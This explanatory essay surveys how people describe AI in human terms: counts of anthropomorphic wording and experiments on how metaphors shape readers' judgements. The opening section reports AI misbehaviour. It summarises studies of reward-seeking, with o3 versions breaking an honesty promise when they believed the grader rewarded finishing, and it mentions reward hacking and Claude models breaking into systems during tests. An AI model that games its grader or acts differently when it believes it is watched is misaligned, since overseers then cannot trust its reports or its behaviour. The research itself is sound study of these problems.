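Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation company Apollo Research and at OpenAI, set out to do this. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" is a human term too, but they tie it to a procedure. They describe an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. A language model expands the description into thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model they are studying on these documents, and a second copy on documents from a world with the two preferences swapped. They then give both copies the same coding tasks.

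The documents describe what each party rewards and never show an AI system going along with it, so that the model can't simply imitate what it has read. The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = log-odds of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't − log-odds of the same behaviour when the preferences are swapped

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

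Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models can recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. The researchers also found that the documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials the documents described only one party, and the researchers tried them on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After fine-tuning on documents in which EU law required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. If the documents described only one party, a model that serves its users could likewise appear to serve the grader.

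To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap changed little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law. The run seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular, though the size of the increase varied between tests.

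The most striking result comes from a task that the model can finish only by breaking its promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing made almost no difference. Nearly all of the gap between the columns comes from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. This is more uncomfortable than a model that simply lies, because the same model would have looked trustworthy to anyone who tested it while it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate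 of broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general, which is why the gap is more informative than either figure alone.

Their last experiment bears on Turner's distinction. When they examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its tests, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Hacking and seeking are different things, as Turner says, but training a model to do the first can apparently bring a good deal of the second. (Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, is one attempt to break such links.)

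None of this yet makes o3 a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The promise-breaking model was completing its task, so it did not have to choose between the task and the reward. Turner has said he would change his mind if a model came out of ordinary reinforcement learning, chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The odd-number transcript looks like an example of the second condition, but it is only one transcript. Højmark's team deliberately use a broader definition. Their "grader" can be a monitor that watches a finished product, and they count a model that satisfies the grader as a means to some other end.

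In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made the one attempt to repeat the result on a different model, and did not find the effect. The ​study compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It was a project for a training course, and Olmo's developers spent nine days on everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, so the o3 result may depend on a longer or different run. But the Olmo result does rule out the simplest reading of the word "reward", that any model trained with one will seek it.

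### Why the trait might spread

*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical toy model, that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce reward-seeking when the training is more varied. Working out what the grader checks and then supplying it can increase reward on every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of test helps only when that kind of test comes up. In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough to make up for its initial rarity.

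Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments into a general framework. It divides a change in how common a trait is among the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each pressure instead of debating it in words. The framework leads to the same prediction about variety when the amount of computing is held fixed. This is a problem for developers, who have good reasons to widen the range of training tasks, including the hope that a model trained on many tasks will learn to do what people intend. Højmark's team doubt that variety alone can teach a model to do so, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims.

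That doubt also applies to reward-seeking as an explanation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seekers plausible also make related motives plausible, all of them centred on doing well in training and tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour, such as training on the test set or playing down problems, as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the product of such a motive. This judgement about a pattern across many incidents may be a good one, but it leaves open which of these motives is responsible.

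### When "the model seeks reward" is a finding

Someone who says that a model seeks reward may mean only that training with a reward made high-scoring outputs more common. Used this way, the phrase is a metaphor for the training update and applies to every model that reinforcement learning has changed, even one with a single parameter. It gives no basis for predicting what the model will do if the test changes. Most reports of reward hacking support only this weaker claim. For example, when o3 redefined the equality check in METR's test, it could have been repeating a habit that had scored well before or reasoning about the scoring program.

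The claim that a model seeks reward is a finding when researchers have changed what the model takes its grader to reward, kept everything else as similar as possible, and seen the model do what the grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else. By that standard, the late version of o3 sought reward on the coding tasks tested, and Olmo 3 did not. Evidence from inside a model can also support the claim. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and when its researchers steered the model against that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Such findings apply only to the situations tested and do not show that the model values reward for its own sake or gets anything like pleasure from it.

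The difference matters in practice because rival explanations of the same misbehaviour lead to different predictions. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". A model pursuing the task should continue even when it has good evidence that nobody will score the result, while a model pursuing the score should put in less effort or do something else. Correcting the grader would help with the model pursuing the score but might do little for the one pursuing the task.

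## How common human terms are in papers, company writing and news

Memorable phrases like "raising AI" may be rare. Several research teams have counted human terms in writing about AI, and their figures range from 5% of research abstracts to 88% of news articles. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the teams counted. None counted training metaphors separately, so the figures cover any wording that treats an AI system as a person, whether it concerns training, everyday use or a product launch.

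### Scoring a sentence by its pronouns

Three of the counts use a measure called AnthroScore. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, built it on a feature of English: speakers call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". A program takes each sentence that mentions an AI system and blanks out the name. RoBERTa, a small language model pretrained to fill in missing words, then gives a probability to every word that could fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

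A = ln(probability of "he", "she" and other human pronouns / probability of "it" and other non-human pronouns)

This table uses two example sentences, "The model learned to fix the bug" and "The model converged after ten hours". The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic follows the method.

| Sentence with the name blanked out | "he" | "she" | "it" | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
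| ____ learned to fix the bug | 30% | 15% | 5% | 9 | 2.2 |
| ____ converged after ten hours | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.05 | −3.0 |

The human pronouns in the first row add up to 45%, nine times the probability of "it", so the score is ln 9, or about 2.2. The remaining 50% goes to other words and doesn't affect the score. A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns fit equally well. In a random sample of real sentences about algorithms, models and similar systems, Cheng and colleagues found an average score of −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun.

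They scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics preprints from 2007 to 2023, plus about 55,000 papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models. Average scores rose over the period in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than the rest. News headlines that cited the preprints scored higher still, even when compared with the abstracts of the papers they cited, so journalists were adding human terms of their own. Among the ten largest subject categories of preprints, only machine learning became more human in its wording, and its much larger share of the papers by the end of the period explains part of the overall rise.

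To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged human-like were more likely to score above average. This is reasonable support for using the score to compare large collections of text. But the average in the random sample was −3.28, so the check doesn't show that 0 is the right cutoff between human and non-human wording.

Some scores are odd. One high-scoring example says that large language models "don't actually think", while a low-scoring one credits DeepMind with models that can mimic human cognition. The score depends on which pronoun fits the gap, and people say "they don't actually think" about other people. "Train" and "retrain" are also among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences in the preprints, presumably because people train athletes and new staff. A high score can therefore come from a word that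 engineers no longer notice is a metaphor.

### From scores to percentages

Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as human-like if at least one of its sentences scored above 0. They applied this test to 158,847 computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model. The human-like share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers that mentioned large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

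The finding is that 40% of abstracts contain at least one human-like sentence, but nearly all of the sentences in those abstracts could still be impersonal. An abstract consisting of the two sentences in the table would have an average score of −0.4, slightly on the side of a thing, but it would count as human-like because of "learned". An abstract with nine sentences like the second and one like the first would also count, although its average would be about −2.5.

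The same test on ACL abstracts gave 5% for 2007 and 11% for 2022. The 2022 figure is a third of the preprint figure for the following January, which is strange because Cheng and colleagues found that computational linguistics scored highest of the ten largest preprint categories. The researchers may have selected abstracts differently for the two collections, or blanked out a different list of names. The writing itself is unlikely to explain the gap. The upward trend within each collection is therefore better evidence than the level in either.

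Among the ACL papers, Ibrahim and Cheng found the highest shares in research on dialogue systems, ethics and interpretability, and the lowest in older subjects such as syntax. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside models, so their heavy use of human terms suggests that ignorance of how models work isn't the main reason people use them.

### Counting by hand

Other researchers have read the texts themselves. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, took the first 100 abstracts from the 2022 ACL conference and found that 81 concerned language models. Of these, 32 (40%) used human terms. They also proposed three grades of wording, with examples about training. "We trained the model" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt the data structure during training" is ambiguous, because it is accurate but a lay reader could take it to mean that the model has human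 abilities. "We taught the model how to understand and predict new information" is explicit, and in their view wrong. (The last example doesn't settle what they would make of "taught" alone, since "understand" would probably have earned the grade anyway.)

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, applied these grades to the abstracts of all long papers at the same conference and to 49 news articles from the BBC, the New York Times and The Register. They graded only statements that made a claim. Three students each spent about 100 hours on the labelling, and an academic settled the final labels.

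| | Conference abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims in each text | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Claims with ambiguous or explicit human terms | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Claims with explicit human terms | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Texts with ambiguous or explicit human terms | 64% | 88% |
| Texts with explicit human terms | 13% | 47% |

The paper's opening summary gives 74% for the abstracts, but the counts in its body come to 386 out of 603, or 64%.

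The share of texts with at least one human term is much higher in news than in research, but the share of claims with one is almost the same. Length explains most of the difference between texts, because a longer text has more chances to include a human term. If every claim in both kinds of text had an independent 23% chance of containing one, 79% of texts with six claims would include a human term, and 98% of texts with fifteen. The real figures are lower because human terms cluster in certain texts, but length affects them in the same way. Length can't explain the difference in the explicit grade, which covers wording like "the model understands" and was about two and a half times as common among claims in the news articles. However, 49 articles from three outlets are a small basis for a conclusion about news in general.

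The choice of threshold matters even more. About 84% of the human-like claims were graded as only ambiguous, a category that includes "learnt" and "predicted". Someone who accepts these as ordinary technical vocabulary and counts only explicit terms would find human-like claims in 13% of abstracts instead of 64%.

Shardlow and colleagues also compared AnthroScore with their own labels on 119 abstracts and found a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A language model trained on those labels reached 0.52. AnthroScore wasn't trained on them, so it was bound to do worse, but 0.19 is low enough to show that the two methods pick out largely different texts. This helps explain how one method could find human terms in 11% of ACL abstracts from 2022 and the other in 64% of a set from the same year.

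### News, social media and the choice of verbs

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, worked with two colleagues to search news writing for places where "AI" or "ChatGPT" appeared with a mental verb such as "learns", "means", "needs" or "understands". They used News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. They had expected such pairings to be widespread but found that they were not (Draisey, 2026, *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*).

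They also read the pairings in context and found that many did not treat AI as human. For example, saying that "AI needs" a lot of electricity treats it no more like a person than saying the same of a fridge would. "Learn" did appear often with "AI", but Mackiewicz told Draisey that some readers would take it to mean learning as a human does, while others would take it to mean something completely different.

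A list of mental verbs leaves out much of what the other researchers counted. The verbs most typical of high-scoring headlines in Cheng and colleagues' data were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", few of which are about thinking. News writers may humanise AI more by describing what it does than by describing what it thinks, in which case both results could be correct. *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphic language as attributing human "capabilities and characteristics" to a system. Because it includes capabilities, this definition could cover plain statements of what software is for, such as "the model translates".

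Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, used AnthroScore on 21,773 items about language models and health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The items were news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. Each item received the average score of its sentences about a language model. In all five channels, the middle half of the items scored below 0, and the researchers concluded that anthropomorphism was neutral to low overall. (The paper is inconsistent about whether news or press releases scored lowest.)

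Averaging explains much of this result. TikTok and Reddit also contained sentences such as "my chatbot cares about me", which scored near or above 2. A post with one sentence at 2 and four at −3 would average −2 and look impersonal, although a reader would probably remember the one sentence. The same post would count as human-like under Ibrahim and Cheng's test.

The two invented sentences about a model that learned to fix a bug and converged after ten hours can serve as one short text for comparing the rules.

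| Rule | Verdict on the two sentences | Result on real texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the sentences (Zhou and colleagues) | −0.4, closer to a thing | Middle half of items below 0 in all five channels |
| At least one sentence above 0 (Ibrahim and Cheng) | Human-like | 40% of computer science abstracts in December 2024 |
| At least one ambiguous or explicit claim (Shardlow and colleagues) | Human-like, because of "learned" | 64% of abstracts, 88% of news articles |
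| At least one explicit claim (same labels) | Not human-like | 13% of abstracts, 47% of news articles |
| A mental verb used in a human sense (Mackiewicz and Aune, as Draisey reports) | Depends on how one reads "learned" | Rarer in news than they expected |

Three studies that measured human terms in different ways all found that they have become more common in research papers. Cheng and colleagues used average scores, Ibrahim and Cheng used their yes-or-no test, and Shardlow and colleagues applied their trained model to 44,870 ACL abstracts going back to the early 1990s. It is harder to say how common the terms are, because respectable figures can be found to show that they are everywhere or that they are rare, depending on the counting rule.

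### What the pronoun method misses

Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, tested AnthroScore on about 600 sentences they chose from research abstracts and labelled by hand. They grouped the sentences by grammar, because a writer can humanise a system with a verb ("the system decides"), an adjective ("malicious AI"), a job title ("the AI coach") or a possession ("ChatGPT's cognitive abilities").

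AnthroScore blanks out the whole phrase that contains the system's name. In "malicious AI", this removes "malicious", the only human word in the phrase, before RoBERTa processes the sentence. With a threshold score of 1, AnthroScore found 11% of the human-like job titles and 2% of the possessions. Blanking out only the name doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves gaps such as "the ____ coach", where no pronoun fits. A rival method that accepts any word in the gap found 78% of the possessions but only 20% of the job titles.

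Another weakness is that other words in a sentence can give away the missing pronoun. If "its" appears later in the sentence, RoBERTa will rate "it" as the likelier word for the gap, however human the rest of the sentence sounds. Lonke and colleagues think such clues caused many of the misses. They also object, more fundamentally, that writers can call a system "it" throughout and still describe it as having a mind.

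Their sentences were a deliberately hard test, so the method probably does better on ordinary prose, where verbs convey more of the human meaning. It also erred mostly by missing human-like sentences. Among the sentences with verbs and adjectives, the human labeller had also marked every one that AnthroScore marked as human-like. Ibrahim and Cheng's percentages are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least by Lonke and colleagues' definition. Cheng and colleagues likewise describe their results as a lower bound, because RoBERTa was trained on English text in which such metaphors were already common.

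Counts of human terms can't be more exact than the definition of what is being counted. When Lonke and colleagues had other linguists label part of the set, agreement between labellers was only 0.39 on one batch and 0.22 on another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaving out the sentences that someone had called inconclusive raised the figures to 0.92 and 0.60. Trained linguists can agree on clear cases such as "conscious AI", but not on borderline ones such as "learned".

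### Company writing about training

Nobody has made a comparable count of company documents, but a few examples show how the style varies. Shardlow and Przybyła judged Google's paper on LaMDA, a chatbot model, to be careful. It mostly kept the researchers' work separate from the model's output, though a few passages were ambiguous, such as one about the model's "confident statements". The Washington Post's report on an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient described the chatbot as "talking about its rights and personhood".

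Google has described its AI agents in a different style from the one it used in the LaMDA paper. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes its description of agents as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" and that shows "reasoning, planning, and memory". The LaMDA paper was for researchers and the description of agents was for possible customers, which may explain the difference in style better than any change in the company's views.

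Phrases about training itself show another limit of the counts. The phrases in this table are examples chosen because they are vivid, and the last column uses the methods described above.

| Writer | Phrase | What it describes | How the counting methods would treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, in a guide | "learn how to answer that question" | Fine-tuning | Easy to count, because "learn" is a human verb |
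| DeepMind, on AlphaGo Zero | "becomes its own teacher" | Reinforcement learning through self-play | Probably a low AnthroScore, because "its" points to "it" |
| DeepSeek, on R1-Zero | "self-evolution" | Reinforcement learning | No human verb to find |
| Anthropic, in Claude's constitution | "analogies to parents raising a child" | The company's relationship to Claude | A comparison, which Lonke and colleagues treat as inconclusive |
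| OpenAI, on its research agents | "research intern" | AI that helps to develop AI | A job title, which AnthroScore usually misses |

The methods work best on "learn", the word in the table that specialists are least likely to hear as a metaphor. They work poorly on comparisons to parents, teachers and interns, which imply whole human relationships. A count of human terms is therefore a poor guide to how often companies compare training to schooling, upbringing or self-improvement. A study of those metaphors would have to search for the comparisons, stage by stage, and record whether the text says "we trained the model", "the model learned" or "the model taught itself", since each describes a different role for the company and the model.

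### Why writers use the terms

LaCroix and colleagues argue that many words in AI have a narrow technical sense and a broad human one, and that a writer can benefit from the broad sense while having to defend only the narrow one. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". For example, if a reader objects that models don't really reason, the writer can reply that "reasoning" only meant writing out intermediate steps, but the word has already influenced the readers who didn't object.

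The best example from LaCroix and colleagues is the paper that popularized chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", with no quotation marks around "reasoning". "Alignment" also has two senses. To the public it suggests harmony between an AI system and human values, but in practice it often refers to training on a narrow stand-in for those values, such as a reward based on people's preferences. LaCroix and colleagues add that when older, hand-written AI programs did something unintended, developers called it a bug.

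LaCroix and colleagues say that glosslighting can result from ambiguous words, mixed audiences and institutions that reward excitement, even when each writer sincerely means the technical sense. A striking term can make a paper look original, set a product apart, give a journalist a story and help a company raise money. An established term is also hard to dispute. People can say "language models hallucinate" without explanation, but anyone who objects has to explain at length that the errors are real and only the word is wrong.

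This account is plausible, but LaCroix and colleagues support it with selected examples and do not measure the benefit. Researchers could test it by showing editors or investors the same result under a title that uses human terms and under a technical one. Some words also fit the account poorly. "Cheating" and "hallucination" are unflattering to a company's product, although they do suggest a mind behind the fault. The broad sense of a word can become more accurate over time. Calling intermediate text "reasoning" was bold in 2022, but it is less of a stretch for models that now prove new theorems.

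Writers also use human terms for more ordinary reasons. Shardlow and colleagues note that funders and editors regularly tell researchers to write for non-specialists, and familiar comparisons are an obvious way to do it. They don't want to ban the terms and expect that their own papers contain plenty of them. Mackiewicz likewise told Draisey that strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake and that writers should consider their readers.

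Cheng and colleagues criticise the use of human terms but also offer the strongest defence of it. They describe researchers as caught in a "double bind" because human metaphors encourage misconceptions, but developers build language models for people to address in human terms. Instructions such as "Think step-by-step" or "Imagine you are" a certain character improve results on many tasks. A chatbot's output uses "I" to refer to the chatbot, and benchmarks compare its answers with people's. A manual that avoided all human language would leave out the instructions that make the system work. Because the human wording here is part of the technology, it can be justified without giving the words a narrower sense.

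This defence covers the use of a model better than it covers training. No one has to address a weight update, and pretraining involves no instructions. The defence partly covers later stages. When Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution written in ordinary moral language, those words are part of the training material, and an accurate description has to repeat them. But writers can still choose the verb for the procedure. Cheng and colleagues suggest writing that a model's "performance is poor" on a task instead of that it "struggles". Writers can do the same for training, and replacing "we taught the model to refuse" with "we fine-tuned the model on refusals" adds no words.

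## What experiments show about wording and readers' judgement

An editor who changes "we taught the model to refuse" to "we fine-tuned the model on refusals" presumably hopes that readers will draw different conclusions. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to texts that differ only in wording and comparing their answers, whereas counting human terms can't show how readers respond. Psychologists have run many such experiments on metaphors for crime, illness and politics, and since 2020 a few research teams have run them on descriptions of AI. The AI experiments mostly describe a finished system, so they bear more directly on phrases like "the model decides" than on training metaphors like "we raised it".

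### Crime as a beast or a virus

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published the best-known experiments of this kind. Across five experiments, 1,482 people read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. The report called crime either a beast or a virus, but gave the same crime figures in both cases. In one experiment, 71% of those who read about a beast wanted tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform. These answers fit the metaphors, since people hunt a beast but look for the source of an infection. Most participants said the crime figures had influenced them, and hardly any thought the metaphor had.

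The metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the report. It seems to have worked by shaping how people interpreted the facts that followed, so "raising AI" in a headline should affect readers more than the same words in the last paragraph.

Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the study in 2014 with several improvements. They added a version with no metaphor, because a difference between the beast and virus versions can't show which metaphor influenced readers. In two of their four experiments, they also asked people what they wanted done about crime before they read the report. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. In 2015 the same group developed the metaphors at greater length and found only partial support for an effect.

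Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and they found an effect again with updated materials. Both sides could be right if the effect is real but small and easily lost when the text or the answer options change. Such an effect would be a poor basis for predictions about a different subject. Some writers on AI still treat the matter as settled. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes the crime experiments as part of decades of research showing that metaphors can "unconsciously change" behaviour, and doesn't mention the failed replications in that passage.

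### How large the effects usually are

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, examined whether metaphorical messages persuade people more than literal ones. In 2002, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found an average correlation of 0.07 between reading the metaphorical version and being persuaded. Stephanie Van Stee published an updated meta-analysis in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.09.

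Correlations this small are hard to picture. Suppose that we pick one reader of the metaphorical version and one reader of the literal version at random, and ask which of them the message persuaded more. If opinions follow a bell curve, a correlation r corresponds to a gap between the two groups, in standard deviations, of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

and the chance that the reader of the metaphor is the more persuaded is the share of a bell curve that lies below d / √2.

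| | Correlation | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that the metaphor's reader is more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Sopory and Dillard, average | 0.07 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Van Stee, average | 0.09 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Sopory and Dillard, best conditions | 0.42 | 0.93 | 74% |

An average metaphor is therefore a weak way to change one person's mind, but it could still matter in a newspaper. If a million readers were evenly split on a question, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that about 70,000 more of them took the side the metaphor favours than if they had all read the literal version. The 17-point gap in the crime experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, roughly double the averages.

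The best conditions in the last row were a single fresh metaphor, placed early in the text, for a subject the audience already knew. This estimate rests on a small part of the evidence, but it suggests which training metaphors to worry about. "Learn" is too familiar to count as fresh. Amodei's comparison of Claude's constitution to a letter from a dead parent is fresh, but few of his readers know much about training, which should weaken its effect.

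In a 2019 meta-analysis of political metaphors covering about 35,000 participants, Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis found that experiments that changed particular words had different results from those that changed the organising idea of a whole message. Researchers may therefore need separate tests for an article that uses "learned" twice and a book-length argument for raising AI like a child.

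### A toddler and a travel executive

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that changed the metaphor for an AI system but kept the system the same. The researchers told participants they would chat with a bot "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group saw no metaphor. Each participant then used the bot to choose a hotel and flights for a trip from Montreal. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who did not know which metaphor the participant had seen.

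The first study had 140 participants. The table compares the two metaphors that suggested low competence (toddler and teenager) with the two that suggested high competence. The last row comes from a separate group of 80 people who read a metaphor but never used the bot. All answers are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
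| Rated ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying the bot, without using it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Before the chat, people believed the metaphor. Afterwards they judged the bot against the expectations the metaphor had set, and they rated the "toddler" more favourably than the "professional". The workers replying as the bot often had to say they didn't have the information, which people seem to have forgiven more easily in a toddler than in a professional.

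The difference in willingness to go on using the bot is about 0.7 standard deviations, five times the average in Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis. Most of this difference may come from the toddler metaphor. In a second study, with 120 people, Khadpe and colleagues tested five metaphors that implied increasing competence, plus a control group. Willingness averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler differed reliably from any of the others. Some of its advantage could be surprise, because people don't expect a toddler to book flights.

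The metaphors affected the conversations less than the ratings. Vocabulary did not differ significantly between the groups, although people wrote more to the bots with warmer metaphors, at 101 words per conversation compared with 82. A company that compares its model to a brilliant graduate may attract more first-time users and then disappoint them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a flattering metaphor keeps people trusting a system after they have seen its mistakes, at least when the mistakes are as obvious as a bot admitting that it doesn't know. Users who cannot spot errors have no such evidence to make them revise their expectations.

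### Mental verbs and responsibility

If a metaphor makes a system sound like a person, readers may blame the system for harm and overlook the people who made it. Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mindful Explanations* with wording from research papers on explainable AI, the study of how to make models' outputs understandable. They searched 3,533 of these papers for sentences in which a model is the subject of a verb such as "consider".

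The researchers then wrote a story about a farming company whose AI model manages its potato fields. The model uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and many people fall ill. One version added that the model "can make decisions" and that it "considers this", referring to the pollution. A plainer version described the model as taking in agricultural data and performing calculations, and stated that the information about pollution influenced its output. A third gave no explanation. The researchers recruited 303 people and kept the 199 who passed their checks. These participants were divided among the three versions and two others borrowed from an older study.

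Readers who saw an explanation with mental verbs rated the model as more aware of the potential harm than readers who saw no explanation, by 0.84 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.28, so the finding is fairly solid. By the bell-curve calculation above, a random reader of "considers this" would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw no explanation about 72% of the time. The plainer explanation raised ratings by only 0.23 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero.

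The evidence about responsibility is much weaker. The mental verbs raised the model's rated responsibility by 0.18 standard deviations, but the interval runs from −0.38 to 0.72, which includes zero. The researchers then told all participants that the experts who built the model knew about the side effects, and asked again. Most people now held the model a little less responsible, but readers of the mental verbs did not. Those readers also blamed the experts less, which the paper's summary calls a "responsibility-concealing effect". The intervals for both differences also include zero. With about 40 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or produced this pattern by chance.

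Information about the experts had a clearer effect than any verb. People rated the experts 1.44 standard deviations more responsible than they had first rated the model. A writer who wants readers to hold developers responsible should probably state what the developers knew before deciding whether to use verbs like "considers".

The story used in the experiment also leaves out "learn", the verb that matters most for training. Hindennach and colleagues classed it as an established technical metaphor. "Learn" and "predict" were the most common human terms they identified, appearing in 199 sentences, compared with 73 that attributed awareness and 85 that attributed decisions. Readers may well infer awareness from "the model considers", but it doesn't follow that they infer it from "the model learned".

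### Who did it, grammatically

Grammar can also affect blame even when the text has no mental verb. In an earlier experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read about a Mrs. Smith who reached for a napkin at dinner. They blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when the text read "she toppled the candle" than when it read "the candle toppled". Another team has since replicated this result.

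Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the effect of wording with a story about an imaginary chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" a system the company had designed. The participants, 122 students in psychology and linguistics classes, rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients out of 100.

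| | AI as the agent | AI as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Responsibility of the company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Responsibility of the patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On average, the wording made almost no difference. Petersen and Almor point out that averages describe these ratings badly, because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. In a statistical model suited to such data, students who rated their experience with AI as low held the AI more responsible when the wording made it the agent, and students with more experience did not (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor also report a significant effect on the company, which students held less responsible when the AI was the agent, although the raw averages differ slightly in the opposite direction. In this kind of model, the figure for wording alone applies only at one level of experience, so it doesn't describe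 the whole group.

These results are suggestive at best. The two stories also differ in more than grammar, since the first has Dr. A.I. trying to give accurate advice "based on what it knew". Experience made a bigger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI 59.6 points of responsibility, and the most experienced quarter gave it 33.8. Even the experienced students had mostly just used AI, so this doesn't show whether real expertise protects engineers. In both versions, including the one with the AI as the grammatical subject, students held the company about 20 points more responsible than the AI.

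### Trust in described products

Critics often warn that describing AI in human terms leads people to trust it too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people, the largest sample of the AI experiments described so far. Emily Bender of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 was one of the researchers. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two shopping assistants or two systems for legal recommendations, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. Participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each described in human-like terms and the other in plain ones, and chose which of the two they would be more likely to trust. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions within each pair.

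When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. They therefore chose the human-like one 51.0% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. When they judged which product would work better for its users in general, they chose the one with the human-like description 50.9% of the time. The margin of error for the first figure is about 1.4 percentage points, or slightly more because each person made several choices, so the experiment rules out a large average effect on this kind of choice.

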